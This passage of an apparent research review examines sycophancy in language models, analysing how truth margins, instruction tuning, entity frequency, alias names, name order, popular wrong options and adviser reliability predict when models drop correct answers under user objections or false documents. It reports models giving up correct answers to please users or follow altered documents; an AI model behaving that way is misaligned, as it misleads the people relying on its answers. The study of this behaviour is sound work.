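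De Marez and colleagues conclude from the controls that the flips are caused by the endorsement of a false answer rather than by the social setting. But the controls lack both an endorsement and a named answer, and naming an answer may have an effect on its own. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this with the sentence "One of the listed options is B", where B was a wrong option. In 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, this sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. It had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence they tried, in which the user insists on B. A large part of the effect can therefore come from repeating the wrong option, even when nobody endorses it.

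### Instruction tuning and the scale of the logits

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant, and many researchers blame this stage for sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, using only questions and wrong answers for which both models initially preferred the truth. For each pair of models, the difference in margin after a challenge is the sum of two parts:

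(S_t of tuned − S_t of base) = (S₀ of tuned − S₀ of base) + (ΔS of tuned − ΔS of base)

The first part is how much more strongly the tuned model preferred the truth before the challenge, and the second is how much less the challenge shifted that preference. Both are in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a margin.

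Instruction tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75 logits, which multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 47,000. The flip rate fell by seven percentage points, from 23.3% to 16.3%, which seems surprisingly small for such a large gain in margin.

One reason is that the median describes a typical answer, while flips happen among answers whose margin is close to the size of the push. For example, tuned models had the same median gain in margin on items with reward offers as on the others, because the margin is measured on the neutral prompt. But with reward offers, the tuned models kept 327 answers that the base models had flipped and flipped 301 that the base models had kept, so the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points.

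The other reason is that instruction tuning increases the overall scale of a model's logits. If every logit doubles, both with and without the challenge, a margin of 2 becomes 4 and a push of 3 becomes 6, so the answer flips exactly as before. The model looks more confident and easier to push, but its choices are the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the temperature multiplies every log-odds ratio by the same factor and so cannot reorder the answers.

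To correct for scale, De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the standard deviation of its own truth margins, which was 3.9 times as large in tuned models as in base models. Before the correction, tuned models appeared to move further towards the false answer than base models, by a median of 2.67 logits. After it, they moved 0.15 standard deviations less, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero after allowing for variation between models. The gain in truth margin shrank to 1.10 standard deviations but remained clearly above zero. Tuned models therefore flipped less because they preferred the truth more strongly, and there is no good evidence that they resisted challenges better in any other way.

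The corrected figure is a better guide to protection than the raw 10.75 logits, because the part of the gain that comes from a larger scale increases the push in the same proportion and so prevents no flips. De Marez and colleagues still treat the raw figure as the relevant measure because flips occur on the raw scale, which would be right if the push stayed the same. A margin of 5 can therefore correspond to different levels of protection in two models, although the order of margins within one model is unaffected. Anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers a certificate covers would need to account for this, since a developer could raise raw confidence without making any answer more stable.

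The benefit of tuning also depended on model size. The median margin rose by 7.68 logits for tuned models and 2.88 for base models from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Larger tuned models were also less sensitive to challenges, while larger base models were slightly more sensitive. De Marez and colleagues then compared worst-case flip rates, meaning each model's flip rate under the manipulation that harmed it most. The tuned model did better in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had at most four billion parameters, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Below seven billion parameters, the median harm was 42 points where tuning hurt, and the median improvement was 9 points where it helped.

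The seven-point average is therefore a poor forecast for a model outside the study. It is statistically reliable when the researchers resample questions, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points, but not when they treat the 23 pairs of models as the sample. The comparison between base and tuned models has 28,704 paired observations, but they come from only 87 distinct questions. The study included no closed models, and its largest model was probably much smaller than current commercial systems.

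Two-option questions also make the flip condition simpler than it is in ordinary use. If the only options are Stockholm and Helsinki, a model that no longer prefers Stockholm must choose Helsinki. In a free-form reply, it could name Oslo or decline to answer. If the user just asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, there is no single false answer against which to measure the margin and the push.

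### Whether the push depends on the margin

By definition, a challenge flips a model from the true answer to the false one when its push toward the false answer is larger than the model's initial margin in favor of the true one. Whether weakly preferred answers flip more often is an empirical question that depends on how the push varies with the margin. If the push were always proportional to the margin, either every answer would flip or none would, and confidence would not help predict which answers flip.

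Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives one reason to expect a push that doesn't depend on the margin:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if one answer were true than if the other were. Suppose the only candidates are Stockholm and Helsinki, and the user is right 80% of the time. The user is then four times as likely to say "Helsinki" if Helsinki is the true answer, so the push should be log 4, or about 1.39, whatever the model believed before. That is enough to flip an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.6, but not one to which it gives 0.9. Some flips of weakly held answers would then be a reasonable response to a fairly reliable user, even though the new answer is wrong. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context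 Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same equation to model how examples in a prompt change a language model's preference between two concepts.

Actual models seem to give their earlier preference less weight than this rule requires. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable a model found each candidate answer, then presented the candidate as the claim of a user or the output of a tool such as a calculator. Written in terms of the truth margin, their model of the result is

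margin after = w × margin before − t

Here w is the weight of the earlier preference and t is the part of the push that comes from the evidence itself. Bayes' rule corresponds to w = 1. On multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. The earlier preference counted for less (w was lower) when the wrong value came from a tool than when the same value came from a user.

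Rearranging the equation gives the push:

push = (1 − w) × margin before + t

When w is below 1, the push grows with the margin, and the answer flips if the earlier margin is smaller than t ÷ w. For example, if t is 1 and w is 0.4, every answer with a margin below 2.5 flips. The answer held at 0.9 to 0.1 has a margin of 2.20, so it flips here but wouldn't under Bayes' rule, while an answer held at 0.95 to 0.05 has a margin of 2.94 and doesn't flip. Strongly preferred answers are still harder to flip, and the earlier preference would stop mattering only if w fell to zero. But within the measured range, an answer needs a margin 1.5 to 5 times as large as under Bayes' rule to withstand the same evidence.

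These weights come from arithmetic, where a model can work out the answer again, so they may be different for recalled facts. Yao and colleagues made a more direct comparison on multiple-choice questions, including a set covering 57 academic subjects. They took the questions each model answered correctly and sorted them into five equal groups by the correct answer's margin over a chosen wrong option. Then they added "I think the answer is B" before each question, with B again standing for the wrong option. The flip rate fell steeply from the group with the smallest margins to the one with the largest. The margin grew several-fold across the groups, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three, too little to cancel the margin's effect.

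The result changed when the same sentence came after the model had answered. Of the instruction-tuned models, OLMo-2 then gave up every answer in its largest-margin group, and Mistral and Llama-3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5's flip rate still depended strongly on the margin, falling from almost 100% in the smallest-margin group to about a quarter in the largest-margin group. The threshold account can explain the other models' results if an objection in conversation produces a push that is larger than nearly all of their margins or that grows with them. In either case, the margin measured before the conversation is little help in predicting which of their answers will survive this kind of objection. De Marez and colleagues put every manipulation in the same prompt as the question, so their flip rates don't cover objections made after an answer.

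### Answers that change without any push

A model that samples its replies may give a different answer when asked again, so flip rates need a matched control. Resampling changes weakly preferred answers more often than strongly preferred ones. If an answer has probability p, the chance that exactly one of two independent samples contains it is 2p(1 − p). The two samples differ at least that often, since they can also differ when neither contains that answer. This minimum is 9.5% for an answer with probability 0.95 and 42% for one with probability 0.7.

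If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, an independent second sample will be wrong with probability 1 − p, even when the first was correct. If it answers 50 questions correctly 95% of the time and another 50 correctly 55% of the time, it will get 75 right on average. Asking again, without challenging its answers, would turn about 15 of those wrong, a flip rate of about 20%. The 50 questions it answers less reliably would account for 84% of these flips.

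Redrawing therefore produces the same pattern that the threshold account predicts. A study that finds more flips among low-confidence answers has to subtract a matched control within each confidence group, because a single overall control would subtract too little from the low-confidence group and too much from the high-confidence one. De Marez and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the two options without sampling.

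Subtracting the control can also hide a real difference. If the model samples its replies, a push of 3 raises the share of wrong answers from 40% to 93% for the answer held at 0.6, and from 10% to 69% for the answer held at 0.9. The weaker answer is wrong more often after the challenge, but its increase is smaller (53 points against 59) because it was often wrong already. A study needs to report each group's flip rate with and without the challenge, as well as the difference.

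These calculations overstate how often a model redraws its answer within a conversation, where its previous answer is still in context. On the hardest arithmetic problems used by Huang and Zhang, three models almost never changed an unchallenged answer, although independent redraws would have disagreed with the first answer 27% to 41% of the time. The full redrawing rate applies when a reworded question is asked in a new session, because the previous answer is no longer in context.

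A model's previous answer also does less to prevent a flip when the model rarely gives that answer. For moral questions on which a model's own samples disagreed, Huang and Zhang replayed conversations that began with its less common verdict. When a fairly confident user then took the opposite side, nine of ten models abandoned that verdict more often than in the control, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points. This happened almost regardless of what the user wrote, so Huang and Zhang interpret it mainly as a return to the model's usual answer rather than deference to the user.

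The same can happen with facts. A model that gives the correct answer, Stockholm, in 3 of 20 samples and Helsinki in the other 17 will sometimes start with Stockholm and then change to Helsinki after an objection. A flip rate based on one sampled reply counts this as the loss of a correct answer. De Marez and colleagues wouldn't count it as a flip, because the model already preferred Helsinki before the objection, which made its truth margin negative.

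## Whether answers about rare facts flip more

If a model has smaller truth margins on rare facts than on common ones, an equally strong challenge should flip more of its answers about rare facts. In Zong and colleagues' paired questions, every model tested was less certain about the rarer of two comparable entities, which makes smaller margins on rare facts likely. But smaller average margins don't guarantee more flips, because the flip rate counts only answers that were correct at first, and the rare facts a model gets right may be the ones it knows well. The most direct evidence comes from asking about the same fact in two different wordings and counting the answers that change.

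### Calling the subject by another name

The footballer Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento are the same person, so a question about him has the same correct answer whichever name it uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built RedirectQA, a test set that changes only the name of a question's subject. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from an alternative title, such as "NYT", to the main article, "The New York Times". The set has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names, and they tested 13 models on it.

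Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023 with public training data, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ but gave "actor" as the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. Some answers changed from wrong to right instead. For example, the model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same player.

The clearest figures come from a preliminary test on PopQA questions, which compared Pythia-12B's answers under a subject's main name and an alternative name. The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. That percentage counts changes in both directions, whereas a flip rate counts only correct answers that become wrong. The published counts imply that the model was right under the main name in 7,106 pairs and wrong under the alternative name in 2,821 of those, a flip rate of about 40%.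 In the other 7,383 pairs, it corrected its answer in 608, or about 8%. The pairs come from 4,292 facts, so facts whose subjects have many alternative names count several times.

On RedirectQA, models were fairly consistent when the spelling of a name changed slightly, as between "Nicolas Sarkozy" and "Nicolas Sarközy". They were less consistent for common mistakes such as "Christian Ronaldo", and least consistent for different names, such as Stevie Wonder's birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins. Initials were especially difficult, while long versions of a name caused fewer changes, perhaps because they often share words with the main name. Larger models tended to be more consistent, though not in every family, and GPT-4o mini also changed some of its answers. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

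One possible explanation is that the model doesn't recognise that the two names refer to the same entity. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names matched, it accepted only 33.4% of the true matches and rejected 71.1% of the false ones, which is barely better than guessing. But it accepted true matches about as often for initials (49.5%) as for long names (46.1%), even though initials disrupted its answers more, so failure to recognise a name can't be the whole explanation.

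### How often the entity and the name appear

Nishida and colleagues also measured frequency in two ways for the ten models with public training data. Entity frequency is how often an entity appears under any name, and surface-form frequency is how often it appears under the exact name in the question. Both correlated positively but weakly with accuracy. For Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.22 for entity frequency and 0.18 for surface-form frequency.

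Well-known entities usually have well-known names, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which estimate how strongly one frequency is associated with accuracy while the other is held fixed.

| Model | Name in the question | Entity frequency | Surface-form frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | Main | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Alternative | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Main | 0.113 | −0.032 |
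| OLMo-2-32B | Alternative | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When a question used the main name, the frequency of that exact name added almost nothing once entity frequency was known. When it used an alternative name, both frequencies mattered, and in the largest OLMo model the name's frequency mattered more. Models therefore seem to transfer only some of what they learn under one name to another. A model can still fail a question about a famous person if the question uses a name that rarely appears in the training data.

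These correlations show that frequency predicts accuracy under a single name, not that it predicts flips. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions about rare entities correctly under the main name and 20% under an alternative, compared with 80% and 60% for famous entities. Accuracy falls by 20 points in both groups. But if switching names never corrects a wrong answer, the flip rate, meaning the share of correct answers that become wrong, is 50% for rare entities and 25% for famous ones. If accuracy under the alternative name were instead 30% for rare entities, both flip rates would be 25%, even though frequency would still predict accuracy under both names.

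The frequency analysis also leaves out the rarest cases. Nishida and colleagues kept a question only if their software found both the entity and the exact name used for it in the training data. This left about 4,300 of 30,560 fact-name pairs. The association with entity frequency remained when they also removed alternative names with ten or fewer mentions, so extremely rare names alone don't explain it.

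### Reversing the order of the names

OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego, although the two statements are equivalent. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this pattern on four relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. They counted how often each name appears in Dolma and asked OLMo2-32B to confirm each fact in both orders. The table covers pairs in which one name had at least 100,000 mentions.

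| Relation | Mentions of the rarer name | Confirmed, famous name first | Confirmed, rarer name first | Minimum share lost by reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spouse | Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 37% |
| Spouse | 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 23% |
| Spouse | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 12% |
| Sibling | Up to 1,000 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 14% |
| Sibling | 1,000 to 10,000 | 84.4% | 79.6% | 6% |
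| Sibling | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3% | 83.6% | 1% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If the model confirms 70.9% of marriages in one order and 45.0% in the other, it must fail to confirm, in the second order, at least 37% of those it confirmed in the first (25.9 of the 70.9 points). This minimum falls steadily for both relations as the rarer name becomes more common, which fairly directly supports the claim that answers about rare facts flip more.

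The difference between the two orders gives only a minimum for the flip rate, because answers lost and gained by the reversal cancel out. When both names were famous, the orders differed by less than a point for spouses and siblings, but the actual flip rate could be much higher.

He and colleagues also counted a fact as confirmed if the model accepted it under any of up to 36 combinations of names, so a user who asks once would probably see more changes. Because the comparison uses only true statements, a general tendency to answer "yes" when a famous name comes first would produce the same gap.

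The pattern fits geography less well. For places that border each other, the model confirmed only about 14% of facts in either order when the rarer name had up to 1,000 mentions, with no statistically significant difference between the orders. A small gap appeared when the rarer name had 1,000 to 10,000 mentions (41.3% against 38.5%). Reversing the order can't reduce confirmations much when the model confirms few facts to begin with, so the gap may peak at moderate frequencies for relations that a model has learned poorly.

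### Statements placed before the question

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to test whether familiar entities are harder to influence through the prompt. They put a short statement (the context) before a question and measured how much it changed the probabilities of the possible answers. For a context c, a question q and possible answers a, the persuasion score is

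persuasion(c) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

where p(a | q) is the answer's probability averaged over all the contexts. The susceptibility score of a question is its average persuasion score over those contexts. If no context makes any difference, the score is 0. If half the contexts make the model certain of Oslo and the other half make it certain of Bergen, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

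Susceptibility is therefore broader than the flip rate. The score can increase when a context raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, or lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 without causing a flip. The score also includes questions the model would get wrong without any context.

Du and colleagues covered 122 relations, such as a country's capital, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. They wrote 600 contexts per relation, split equally among plain claims, emphatic claims and denials. Only six of the 600 mention any given entity, so a question's score may mostly reflect how much statements about other entities affect the model's answer. Statements that mentioned the entity were usually more persuasive, but they would have to be 99 times as persuasive as the others to contribute half of the score.

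For Pythia-6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible to influence than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues also counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer in about a third of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The rank correlation between this frequency and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency explains roughly 5% of the variation in rank. Frequent entity-answer pairs mostly had low susceptibility scores, while rare pairs ranged from low to high.

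The researchers also compared susceptibility with a measure closer to a flip rate, the share of conflicting contexts after which the model kept its original answer instead of adopting the one in the context. For open questions, the model generally kept its answer more often when susceptibility was low. For yes-or-no questions, typical susceptibility was higher where the model kept its answer more often, the opposite of what we would expect if susceptibility measured flips. The correlation of −0.23 pools both kinds of question and comes from models without instruction tuning, so it is weak evidence about how current assistants respond to false documents.

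Unfamiliar names can also cause errors even when the document is correct. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of each text by replacing the names, dates and other numbers but keeping the structure. All nine models tested were less accurate on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, for example, fell by 7.0 percentage points.

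Some questions had the same correct answer in both versions, so they are closer to a test of flips. On the reasoning questions among these, accuracy was 3.3 points lower on the invented version for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.0 points lower for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. These are net changes, and they compare famous entities with invented ones, so they don't measure how the effect differs between moderately rare and common names. When models failed on an invented text, they rarely gave the answer from the real one. Familiar names therefore seem to help models use a document in some way other than helping them recall the answer.

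None of these experiments had a user object to an answer the model had already given. When Yao and colleagues tested such an objection, some models gave up nearly all their answers. In models like those, answers about rare and common facts would flip at about the same rate.

### Popular answers that were easier to overturn

Popular facts can also be less stable than rare ones. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to accept a false fact, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and checked which other answers changed. They used a network of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are linked if they share an entity. After training a model on a false fact, they retested it on facts up to five links away that it had previously answered correctly.

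About 36% of these answers became incorrect, ranging from 21% in Gemma-4-31B to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. In all four models, answers about facts that Zhang and colleagues classed as popular flipped more often than the others. Pairs with very similar names also flipped more often (64%), but they made up less than 1% of the pairs tested, so name similarity doesn't explain the overall rate.

The training changes the model's weights, unlike a false statement in a prompt, so the result doesn't contradict the idea that models are less likely to change their answers about strongly learned facts when challenged in a prompt.

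Zhang and colleagues' measure of popularity also differs from fact frequency, because it counts how many facts in the network have the same answer. The fact that a town is in the United States therefore counts as popular, even if the town hardly appears in the training data. Their measure has a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how often the answer appears in Wikipedia and 0.24 with the answer's page views.

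A common answer is also easier to guess. If a model tends to name the United States when it can't recall which country a town is in, it will often be right, and many of its initially correct answers about "popular" facts will be guesses. Training on a false fact could then change its default guess and flip many of those answers together. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that popular facts share internal pathways with many other facts. Both explanations are possible, and testing whether the models could reliably recall the affected facts before the training would help distinguish them.

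### How well known the wrong answer is

A rare fact may be easier to overturn when the competing answer is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions, changing only the three wrong options for each question and measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. Its most quoted results come from the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy had a correlation of −0.89 with the popularity of the option it chose. But a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed in that version, because any mistake means choosing an option more popular than the correct one.

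Accuracy is a better test of whether popular wrong options cause more errors. The table uses their results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the truth | All less popular than the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
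| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options made little difference to the accuracy of the four smaller models, and Gemma did slightly better with them. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name is sometimes easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question. Claude and Gemini, however, were about nine points less accurate with popular wrong options than with unpopular ones. The effect may therefore be larger in more capable models, which make fewer errors from not knowing the answer.

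Abdallah and colleagues also tested whether models keep answers they already know. Five models first answered questions without options, then answered the ones they had gotten right again as multiple choice, with popular wrong options. They flipped to a wrong option on 48% of these 1,529 answers. It's unclear how much of this loss comes from the popularity of the options, since the change in format could also cause errors. Gemma-2-9B chose correctly on 33.5% of the questions it had just answered correctly, about the same as its 33.6% on all the questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Gemma probably had trouble with the format itself. To isolate the effect of popularity, the researchers would have to test the same known answers with unpopular wrong options.

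They also report that about 29% of the errors made with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right with unpopular ones, and they treat this as evidence that popularity caused those errors. But the four smaller models above have nearly the same accuracy with both sets of options, so switching from unpopular to popular options must correct about as many of their answers as it makes wrong. Changes in both directions could happen because the models' answers are unstable when the options change.

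Despite these doubts, the popularity of the suggested wrong answers could distort a comparison between rare and common facts. About half of the correct answers in the MuSiQue questions scored below 0.1 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer chosen without regard to popularity will more often be better known than the correct answer if the correct answer is obscure. If a test suggests Paris for "Which village was she born in?" and a small town for "What is the capital of France?", a difference in flip rates could come from the rarity of the facts or the popularity of the suggestions.

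### Lucky guesses, harder questions and confidence

Rare facts could flip more often even if the ones a model really knows are just as stable as common facts. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a group and guesses the rest, with a probability g of being right. The share of its correct answers that are guesses is

(1 − k)g ÷ [k + (1 − k)g]

Consider a model that knows 20% of the rare facts and 80% of the common ones, and whose guesses are right 10% of the time (g = 10%). Guesses make up 29% of its correct answers about rare facts and 2% of those about common facts. If a rewording flips 10% of known answers and 90% of guesses, it will flip 33% of the correct answers about rare facts and 12% of those about common ones. The whole difference comes from guessing, because known answers flip at the same rate in both groups. With four answer options, g rises to 25%, and guesses make up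 half of the correct answers about rare facts.

Whether the model guessed an answer or had learned it poorly matters more for explaining flips than for predicting them. In both cases, a user who asks about an obscure subject is more likely to see the answer change. But the size of the difference will depend on how easy the questions are to guess, so a result may not carry over from multiple-choice questions to open ones, or from countries to villages.

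Requiring a model to answer several wordings of a question correctly would remove many guesses. It would also remove many weakly learned facts, which could hide a real effect of knowledge strength. Reporting flip rates before and after this filter would show how much guessing contributes to them.

Questions about rare subjects may also be harder in themselves, which is the problem Zong and colleagues' paired questions address. Nishida and colleagues kept the fact the same when they changed its subject's name, so the fact's difficulty can't explain why an answer changed. It could still explain why answers changed more often for one group of facts than for another.

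Frequency may affect flips only by changing confidence. If so, answers about rare and common facts with the same truth margin should flip equally often under the same challenge. If answers about the rare facts still flipped more, the model would have to be responding differently to the challenge itself. Ni and colleagues found that document counts improved predictions of whether an answer was correct, even when token probability was already known. This makes a separate role for frequency plausible, but predicting whether an answer is correct is different from predicting whether it will flip.

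Matching facts by confidence can introduce a further error when a tester estimates confidence from only a few samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer about half the time for most rare facts but nearly always for most common ones. If a rare fact and a common fact each get 18 correct replies out of 20, the rare fact's score is more likely to be partly luck, and it would probably fall in a new set of samples. Rare facts would then appear to flip more at equal confidence, when the model was actually less confident about them. A tester can avoid this problem by using token probabilities or by drawing more samples to check that the groups still match.

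A test that separated these explanations would compare rare and common facts about the same relation, using the same question wording. It would match the facts by their truth margins over a specific false answer, choose equally popular false answers, and apply the same challenge with a matched control. The Pythia and OLMo models suit this test because researchers can count facts in the training data and read token probabilities. Nishida and colleagues had frequency counts and pairs of answers to the same question, but didn't match confidence. De Marez and colleagues measured margins and flips but didn't count how often the facts appeared in training.

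Common facts differ from rare ones in ways that are hard to measure, so even a carefully matched comparison would leave some doubt. Researchers could reduce this doubt by inventing facts and training a small model ten times on a randomly chosen set of them and a thousand times on the rest. Any average difference in flip rates would then come from how often the model had seen the facts. Comparing facts with equal margins would help show how much of that difference arises because repetition changes the model's confidence.

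## Whether low-confidence answers flip more

If a challenge overturns an answer only when it outweighs the model's preference for that answer, weakly preferred answers should flip most easily. Early support came from tests with altered documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models 1,294 questions from six datasets, covering drug doses, recent news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. The models answered from memory, then again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. Alterations included multiplying a dose by 1.5 or 10, and replacing Miami with Fort Lauderdale or the absurd "Miameme".

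For models with accessible token probabilities, the researchers grouped the questions by the probability of the model's first answer and calculated how often its second answer matched the document. In all six datasets, models adopted the document's answer less often when their first answer had been more probable, with fitted slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, a model that adopted the document's answer 90% of the time when its own answer had a probability of 0.1 would adopt it 54% of the time at a probability of 0.9. At a slope of −0.1, it would adopt it 82% of the time.

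Confidence made more difference for dates than for news, perhaps because the news stories were too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document. GPT-4 followed documents less often, and its confidence made more difference, when it was prompted to use its own judgment than when it was prompted to rely strictly on the document.

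Wu and colleagues don't report these slopes separately for first answers that were correct, so they are not slopes of the flip rate. Many first answers were wrong. Llama-3 gave its first answers an average probability of 0.73 but got only 23% of them right. When the first answer was correct and the document was wrong, Claude Opus flipped 42% of its answers, GPT-4o 67% and Llama-3 79%.

Using token probabilities to choose between answers undid some of this damage. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers to each question with and without a document, and ranked each answer's probability among the answers given under the same condition. They then kept whichever of the two answers ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and the model gave up correct answers for false documents about two-thirds less often. But it also rejected correct documents in favour of its own wrong answers about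 four times as often (8.5% against 2.1%). Randomly restoring answers given without a document, at a rate that produced the same share of these errors, would have given an accuracy of only 57.5%.

### Changes of mind after advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes a matched control, which ClashEval lacks. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

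A second prompt introduced advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer matched Gemma's first answer, was the other option, or was hidden. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could vary its answer and stated accuracy independently. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma had no memory outside the prompt, so it could not recall a hidden answer. The researchers tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations.

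| Advice | Changed answer, first answer visible | Changed answer, first answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | 0% | about 12% |
| Same option | 0% | near 0% |
| Other option | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% follows from the other figures in its column. The row with concealed advice is the matched control. When the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer without opposing advice, so the advice accounts for all of the 39.2%. When the first answer was hidden, the advice accounts for about 73 of the 85 percentage points. These figures count all answer changes, including those from wrong to right.

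Gemma's resistance to changing an answer depended on whose answer it was shown. When the prompt attributed the answer to a different language model, Gemma's rate of change was about the same whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Simple copying can't explain the resistance, because Gemma often rejected wrong answers presented as its own. When the task was to pick the even number from a pair, it changed such answers 74.5% of the time.

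This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that models gave up more answers when a user's claim came after the answer than when it came before the question. But Yao and colleagues moved the claim, while Kumaran and colleagues kept the advice in the second prompt and changed only whether the model could see its first answer. An objection in a later message could be especially persuasive even if a model is somewhat harder to persuade when it can see its own answer. An ordinary chat resembles the condition where the first answer was visible. Supplying a document with a fresh question is closer to the condition where it was hidden.

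Confidence predicted changes even without advice. When the first answer was hidden and the advice concealed, the rate of change fell in a roughly straight line as initial confidence rose, which is what redrawing alone would produce. Opposing advice gave a different shape. For advisers with stated accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the researchers used 10,000 questions per condition and fitted the curve

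P(change) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

where x is initial confidence, a is the highest rate of change, c is the midpoint of the drop and b sets its steepness. This curve explained 96% of the variation in the rate of change, compared with 69% for a straight line. The fitted values of b ranged from −11.8 to −18.5. With a = 1, b = −15 and c = 0.77, for example, the model would change 82% of answers held at 0.67 but only 18% of those held at 0.87.

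Gemma changed half its answers at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, 0.92 when it was 60% accurate and 0.96 when it was 70% accurate. Low-confidence answers flipped more, but the confidence below which most answers flipped rose with the adviser's accuracy. If a test included only answers with confidence below 0.7, nearly all of them might flip, and confidence could appear irrelevant.

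Kumaran and colleagues found similar resistance to changing a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Initial confidence also helped predict whether Gemma changed its answer on four-option factual questions, and a statistical model fitted to those questions closely matched Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics. Latitude questions are still an unusual test of factual recall, because a model that has never learned a town's latitude can estimate it from the country.

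### When changing an answer is reasonable

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these changes of mind. If a model gives its answer a probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability r chooses the only other option, the probability that the model's answer is correct becomes

p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an answer the model holds with 0.6 confidence, the probability that the answer is correct falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39. The other option is now more likely, so switching is reasonable. For an answer held with 0.95 confidence, the probability falls only to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89, so the model should keep it. In general, the model should switch when its initial confidence, p, is lower than the adviser's accuracy, r.

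| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is reasonable | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma's switching points come from the condition in which its first answer was hidden. In that condition, it gave advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy the weight appropriate for 77% accuracy, and advice from one with 70% accuracy the weight appropriate for 96%. If the 70% adviser had disagreed with the answer held at 0.95 confidence, Gemma would have abandoned that answer about half the time, although the advice should have lowered its confidence only to 0.89.

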